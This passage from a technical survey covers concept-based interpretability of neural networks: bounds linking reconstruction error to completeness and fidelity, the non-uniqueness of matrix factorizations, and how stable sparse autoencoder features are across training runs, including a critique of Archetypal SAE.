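In *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023) found signs that concepts can correlate with a text classifier's predictions without causing them. They used Yeh and colleagues' method to find a set of concepts in BERT on film reviews, then removed one concept at a time and measured how accurately the rest recovered BERT's predictions. On average, the accuracy changed by only 0.06 percentage points. In a smaller transformer, PCA's concepts recovered 85 per cent of the predictions, but removing one changed the accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

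The HI-Concept method adds a reward for concepts whose removal changes the output. For BERT, removing a concept found by HI-Concept changed the accuracy by an average of 9.47 points.

The HI-Concept removal test on BERT shows that complete sets of concepts can differ greatly in how much each concept matters. It is weaker evidence about which concepts BERT uses, because it removes concepts before a learned mapping rebuilds the activation. HI-Concept trains that mapping to make the effects of removal large, so some of the sensitivity may come from the mapping instead of BERT. The tiny effects for the other methods could also be due to redundancy among their concepts. Removing the concepts from BERT's original activations, one at a time and in groups, would be a better test.

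### From reconstruction error to completeness

Kůr and colleagues measure completeness against the network's outputs and relate it to how well the concepts rebuild the activations. Let $u$ be the concept coefficients for an input, $a$ its activation and $\hat a$ the activation rebuilt from $u$. With double bars for the root mean square over all inputs, their result is

$$\underbrace{\inf_r \|f - r(u)\|}_{\text{incompleteness}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\|f - g(\hat a)\|}_{\text{fidelity error}} \;\le\; L \, \underbrace{\|a - \hat a\|}_{\text{reconstruction error}}$$

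Incompleteness is the smallest error that any function of the coefficients can achieve. Rebuilding the activation from them and applying the head is one such function, so its error is at least the incompleteness, which gives the first inequality.

The second uses the steepness $L$ of the head, defined so that changing the activation by some distance changes the output by at most $L$ times that distance. Since $f = g(a)$, this gives $|g(a) - g(\hat a)| \le L\,|a - \hat a|$ for every input. Squaring both sides, averaging over the inputs and taking the square root gives the result.

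Concepts that reconstruct the activations perfectly are complete. Lowering the reconstruction error also lowers the upper bound on incompleteness, but the bound can still be too high to be useful if the head is steep, meaning that small changes in the activations can cause large changes in its output. This agrees with the finding in *FACE* that a small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee similar predictions.

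A large reconstruction error doesn't imply incompleteness, however. In the earlier three-channel example, the activation $(3,0,1)$ had the non-negative reconstruction $(2,0,2)$. With class weights of $(1,-1,1)$, the steepness is $\sqrt{3}$ and the reconstruction error is $\sqrt{2}$, so the bound allows the output to change by up to 2.45. But the score is 4 in both cases, because the error lies in a direction that doesn't affect the head's output.

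*FACE* instead limits the change in predicted probabilities, using the KL divergence that it penalises during factorisation. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities add up to at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. For the ImageNet divergences given earlier, this limit averages 0.66 for *FACE* and 0.69 for CRAFT. The sum can be at most 2, so the guarantee is fairly weak. Increasing the penalty too far made the concepts less faithful on both ImageNet and COCO.

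### When contributions add up to the output

An explanation often assigns each concept a contribution and presents the prediction as their sum. Kůr and colleagues prove that this sum is exact for the rebuilt output $g(\hat a)$ when the path from the coefficients to the output is linear apart from a constant. Class scores meet this condition if the concepts rebuild the activation by a weighted sum and only linear operations follow. The sum of the contributions and the constant then differs from the original output by exactly the fidelity error. MCD's split across subspaces has no such error because it keeps the remainder.

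On a non-linear path, the contributions of individual concepts may not sum to the output. For example, XOR can be written as $u_1 + u_2 - 2u_1u_2$, which equals 0 when both coefficients are 1. Adding either concept to an empty input raises the output from 0 to 1, which suggests that each contributes 1, for a total of 2. Removing either concept from the full input also raises the output from 0 to 1, which suggests that each contributes $-1$, for a total of $-2$.

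For smooth functions, Kůr and colleagues show that this discrepancy is at most $M\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|u\|_2^4}$, where $M$ is the maximum rate at which the gradient changes. In this example, $M$ and the squared length of $u$ are both 2, so the bound is 4, twice the actual discrepancy.

### How tight the bounds are

Kůr and colleagues tested their bounds on ResNet-50, using PCA, NMF, k-means, a sparse autoencoder and an autoencoder with a non-linear decoder. Each method found 5, 25 or 50 concepts for all of ImageNet. The fidelity error was about a quarter of its bound just before the final layer. It was about a tenth at the last convolutional stage, because errors at different positions partly cancel when the head averages them.

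The limit greatly overstates the error, but by a similar factor for every method. Just before the final layer, the ratio of the error to the limit was always between 0.25 and 0.27. In this experiment, a clearly lower reconstruction error therefore meant a lower fidelity error too. *FACE* found the opposite order for some methods, but it compared probabilities instead of class scores, and its methods also prepared the images differently.

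Incompleteness can't be computed exactly, because nobody can try every function. Kůr and colleagues trained new functions on the concept coefficients, which reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9 per cent. This suggests that the coefficients contain little information that the original head doesn't already use, but a better function could still exist.

With the four linear decoders, the contributions added up almost perfectly to the rebuilt score, but that score differed substantially from the network's own, with a fidelity error of about 6 points of class score. With the non-linear decoder, the upper bound on the contributions' total error was hundreds of times too high, which makes it useless in practice for judging an explanation.

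In language models, too, fidelity can be high even when reconstruction is poor. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found that sparse autoencoders trained end to end generally had a large reconstruction error but changed the model's predictions little. When the researchers extended these errors in the same direction, the effect stayed small at first and then rose sharply. The predictions therefore did depend on those directions, but only weakly at the errors' original size.

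A language model can predict text substantially worse with rebuilt activations even when the fidelity score is close to 100 per cent. Setting a layer's activations to zero makes the model's predictions worse, and a common fidelity score is the percentage of this damage avoided by using the rebuilt activations instead. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a score of 98.2 per cent for an autoencoder with 16 million features in GPT-4. Yet with the rebuilt activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. Zeroing a layer does so much damage that the remaining 1.8 per cent is still a large loss.

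## Stability: whether a second run finds the same concepts

A concept can be coherent and important and still disappear when a researcher runs the same method again. Such a concept depends on the procedure as well as the network. Concepts can disappear even with perfect data and no fitting error, because one activation matrix can have several exact factorizations.

### Two exact answers for one matrix

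Suppose a layer has two channels, and three images have the activations

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both factorizations satisfy the constraints of NMF and have zero error, so $A$ gives no basis for choosing between them. In one, the first image contains a single concept, $(2,1)$. In the other, it contains two units of $(1,0)$ and one of $(0,1)$.

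Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, give the general reason. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$UV = (UQ)(Q^{-1}V)$$

so without constraints, every solution comes with infinitely many others. Non-negativity excludes any $Q$ that would put a negative number in either factor, but here it still leaves infinitely many. Any two non-negative directions that enclose the data will do, including $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$. (Changing the order or scale of the concepts also changes $U$ and $V$, but researchers ignore this because the concepts stay the same.)

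NMF has only one answer if every part occurs alone in some input and has a channel that no other part activates. The first requirement is called separability. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) traces it to hyperspectral imaging, where it means that each material on the ground fills at least one pixel by itself. The earlier example of wheels and lettering met both requirements, since each part appeared alone in an image and had its own channel. Here, $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ each occur alone, but the second requirement fails because each activates both channels.

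According to *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022), most data sets do not meet these requirements. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) describes a weaker condition that is also enough. With three or more parts, this condition does not require pure examples, but every part must be completely absent from some inputs. These theorems concern exact factorizations, so they guarantee little about real activations, which a small dictionary only approximates.

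### What the impossibility theorem rules out

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a broader result about disentangled representations, which have a separate number for each independent factor behind the data, such as an object's shape and its position. They showed that one can always mix independent factors so that each mixture depends on every factor, while the mixtures have exactly the same distribution as the original factors.

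If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent standard normal variables, so are $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Nothing in the data shows which pair produced it. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they could not pick out the good models without labels.

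Concept discovery may still be possible despite the theorem. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real data may have structure that suitable assumptions can exploit. Their theorem lets the factors produce the data in any way, whereas most discovery methods assume that activations are weighted sums with non-negative or sparse coefficients. Such assumptions can be enough to recover the factors. For instance, a researcher can recover independent sources if they are mixed linearly and are not normally distributed.

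The theorem does imply that the data alone cannot determine a unique answer, so uniqueness has to come from the assumptions. If the assumptions do not fit the network, a method can return the same wrong concepts every time. The data may also lack the information needed to separate two features, as with the dog's head that always appears with fur. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no reconstruction objective can reliably separate such features without a further assumption.

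### Measuring agreement between runs

To measure stability, researchers fit the concepts again on other data or from another random start. The Hungarian algorithm then pairs each concept in one dictionary with a different concept in the other, so that the total similarity is as high as possible. For dictionaries $V$ and $V'$ with $k$ concepts each, the score is the average cosine similarity of the pairs:

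$$\max_{\pi} \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \cos(v_j, v'_{\pi(j)})$$

Some studies report one minus this average, so that lower is better.

The two dictionaries in the example above have a high score of 0.89, even though one represents the first image with one concept and the other with two. Non-negative vectors reach a high cosine more easily because they can never point in opposite directions.

Fel and colleagues tested the stability of PCA, k-means and NMF by fitting concepts to different subsets of 1,000 images. On ResNet-50, the instability score was 0.38 for PCA, 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for k-means. The order was the same on the other two networks.

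PCA probably does badly because several directions capture almost the same amount of variation, so a small change in the data can rotate them. The measure also favours the other two methods. Their vectors are non-negative here, and cluster centres for images of one class are likely to resemble the class average, so even badly matched centres would have a fairly high cosine. Scores for randomly matched concepts would show how much of the difference is real.

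### Autoencoders with different random starts

Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations well, but their dictionaries vary more between runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on an MLP layer of the language model Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same feature in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

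By this standard, the two autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 features. For a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well.

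*Position* reports a more encouraging result for TopK autoencoders on the same model, with an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features. The two results are compatible because *Position* reports an average rather than the share of features above a threshold, and it used a dictionary half the size, a different part of the model, and the settings that gave the highest consistency. Features that were active more often were more stable, with an average similarity of 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most common.

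*Position* also gives a theoretical reason to expect stability. If no two different sparse sets of coefficients produce the same activation, then enough varied data has only one exact sparse factorization, apart from order and scale. The theorem relies on $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ examples, for $d$ features of which $k$ are active. That is 940,800 examples for 16 features with three active, and more than $10^{360}$ for 16,384 features with 64 active. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also concerns exact factorizations, and real autoencoders leave some reconstruction error.

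Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature of one run had a close counterpart in the others. About 52 per cent of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. More training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8 per cent after ten billion tokens.

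The unstable features were usually rare and often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their rarity. The individual directions changed from run to run, but they spanned largely the same subspace.

We would expect features to differ between runs if a concept has several dimensions. For the weekday circle, one run could place its features at certain angles in the plane and another run could place them in between. Bhalla and colleagues explain that an autoencoder can capture a curved concept either with a small group of features that spans the whole shape or with many features that each cover one region of it. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the instability with artificial data. They placed 20 of 100 known features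 in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs, while the other 80 almost always did. They acknowledge that this does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model has the same cause.

The type of autoencoder also matters, but the studies disagree about how. Paulo and Belrose found TopK autoencoders less stable than those with the ordinary sparsity penalty, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues, although the ordinary type also reconstructed activations less accurately. *Position* found TopK autoencoders more stable.

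### Confining concepts to combinations of real activations

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to make autoencoders stable by restricting where a concept vector can lie. They write the dictionary as

$$V = WC, \qquad W \ge 0, \quad \text{each row of } W \text{ sums to } 1$$

where the rows of $C$ are fixed points taken from the data. Every concept vector is then a weighted average of those points. In the example at the start of this section, no average of the three activations points along $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. With two concepts, the only exact solution left is $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, up to scale.

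Using every activation as a row of $C$ would be impractical, so Fel and colleagues used 32,000 k-means centres. A relaxed version adds a small correction to each concept vector, because averages of the centres cannot reach the most extreme activations.

On DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between runs was 0.93 for the relaxed archetypal autoencoder and 0.54 for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. Both explained about 89 per cent of the variation in the activations. Semi-NMF also reached 0.93 but explained only 67 per cent. Archetypal autoencoders therefore seemed to be as stable as the older methods and as accurate as the newer ones.

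### The objection in *Ablating Archetypes*

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) argues that the runs agreed because they began with the same dictionary. In the published code, $W$ starts as the identity matrix and the correction starts at zero, so every run that uses the same $C$ begins with identical concept vectors. The encoders start differently, but the stability score compares only the dictionaries. The paper distinguishes stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilization, where runs that start differently become more alike.

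They tested this by removing the restriction to weighted averages while keeping the k-means start. They also gave an ordinary TopK autoencoder the same start. The table shows the distance between two runs (lower is more stable) and $R^2$, the share of variation explained.

| Autoencoder | Distance, DINOv2 | $R^2$, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | $R^2$, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
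| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Archetypal, restriction removed | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |
| Ordinary, k-means start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

Removing the restriction made the runs agree more. The last two rows are identical because the two versions perform the same calculation, so they count as one piece of evidence, as Brzozowski and Chung point out.

In a further experiment on Pythia-160M, the archetypal autoencoders started from different random dictionaries. The average distance from a concept vector to its nearest counterpart in the other run fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 after 50 million tokens. For ordinary autoencoders, it fell to 0.17. The restriction therefore did not help the runs converge here and may have slowed them. Another possible explanation is that random averages are a poor starting point for this method.

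Their second objection is that cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, so it can be high just because vectors share a large average. The vectors $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ have a cosine of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions once their average is subtracted. Among the k-means centres for DINOv2, the average cosine was 0.30 before centring and about zero afterwards. *Archetypal SAE* reports that the activations were standardized, which would remove this problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no standardization in the public code. That code may differ from the code used in the experiments, and the argument about starting points does not depend on whether the activations were standardized.

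The ablations are convincing evidence that a shared start can produce the reported kind of stability without the archetypal restriction, but they are small. Brzozowski and Chung used one layer of one language model and one class of images, rabbits, whereas the original study trained on all of ImageNet. They did not vary the settings, and they note that longer training could change the order of the results. Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

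The objection also does not apply to all of the original evidence. Fel and colleagues made collages of known objects and tested whether a single concept could detect each object. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal autoencoder was 94 per cent accurate, compared with 81 per cent for TopK and 77 per cent for k-means. This test does not compare runs, so a shared start cannot inflate its results in the same way.

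Shared starting weights may affect other studies too. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on different amounts of data from Gemma 2 2B. A BatchTopK autoencoder trained on 50 million activations reconstructed about as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 29 per cent of its features had a close match in the one trained on more data. With five million activations, only 2 per cent did. In two of the three example pairs they show, the matched features have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely among thousands of features unless the runs began with the same weights. If they did, independent runs might agree even less.

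### Whether instability matters

Two dictionaries can both predict a model's behaviour and still give different explanations. Suppose the head in the opening example has weights $(2,-1)$, so the third image, $(3,3)$, has a score of 3. With the first dictionary, the concept $(2,1)$ contributes 3 and $(1,2)$ contributes nothing. With the second, $(1,0)$ contributes 6 and $(0,1)$ contributes $-3$. Each dictionary correctly predicts how the score changes when a researcher removes one of its concepts. But an analyst would conclude from the first dictionary that the class depends on one concept, and from the second that it depends on two with opposite effects.

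Paulo and Belrose regard an autoencoder's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a complete list of what the model uses. On this view, instability does little to weaken a specific claim that has been tested. For example, if suppressing a blue-feather feature changes which bird the model predicts, that result holds whether or not another run would find the same feature.

*Position* replies that a decomposition is much more useful if its parts are stable. Otherwise, researchers have to interpret every new dictionary from scratch, and others cannot easily check an explanation built from one run's features. Gerasimov and colleagues give another reason to measure stability. Features from a network with random weights can pass tests of coherence, but when they trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few of the features were stable.

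How much stability a researcher needs depends on the claim. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking stability whenever studying individual features, but not necessarily when the aim is only good reconstruction. Stability matters most for claims that a model lacks a concept. If a third of the features in one run have no match in eight other runs, a concept missing from a single dictionary may well be present in the model.

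One remedy is to combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several autoencoders, built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary and had far fewer unstable features. But selecting for stability also favours common patterns, much as ACE's size filters do.
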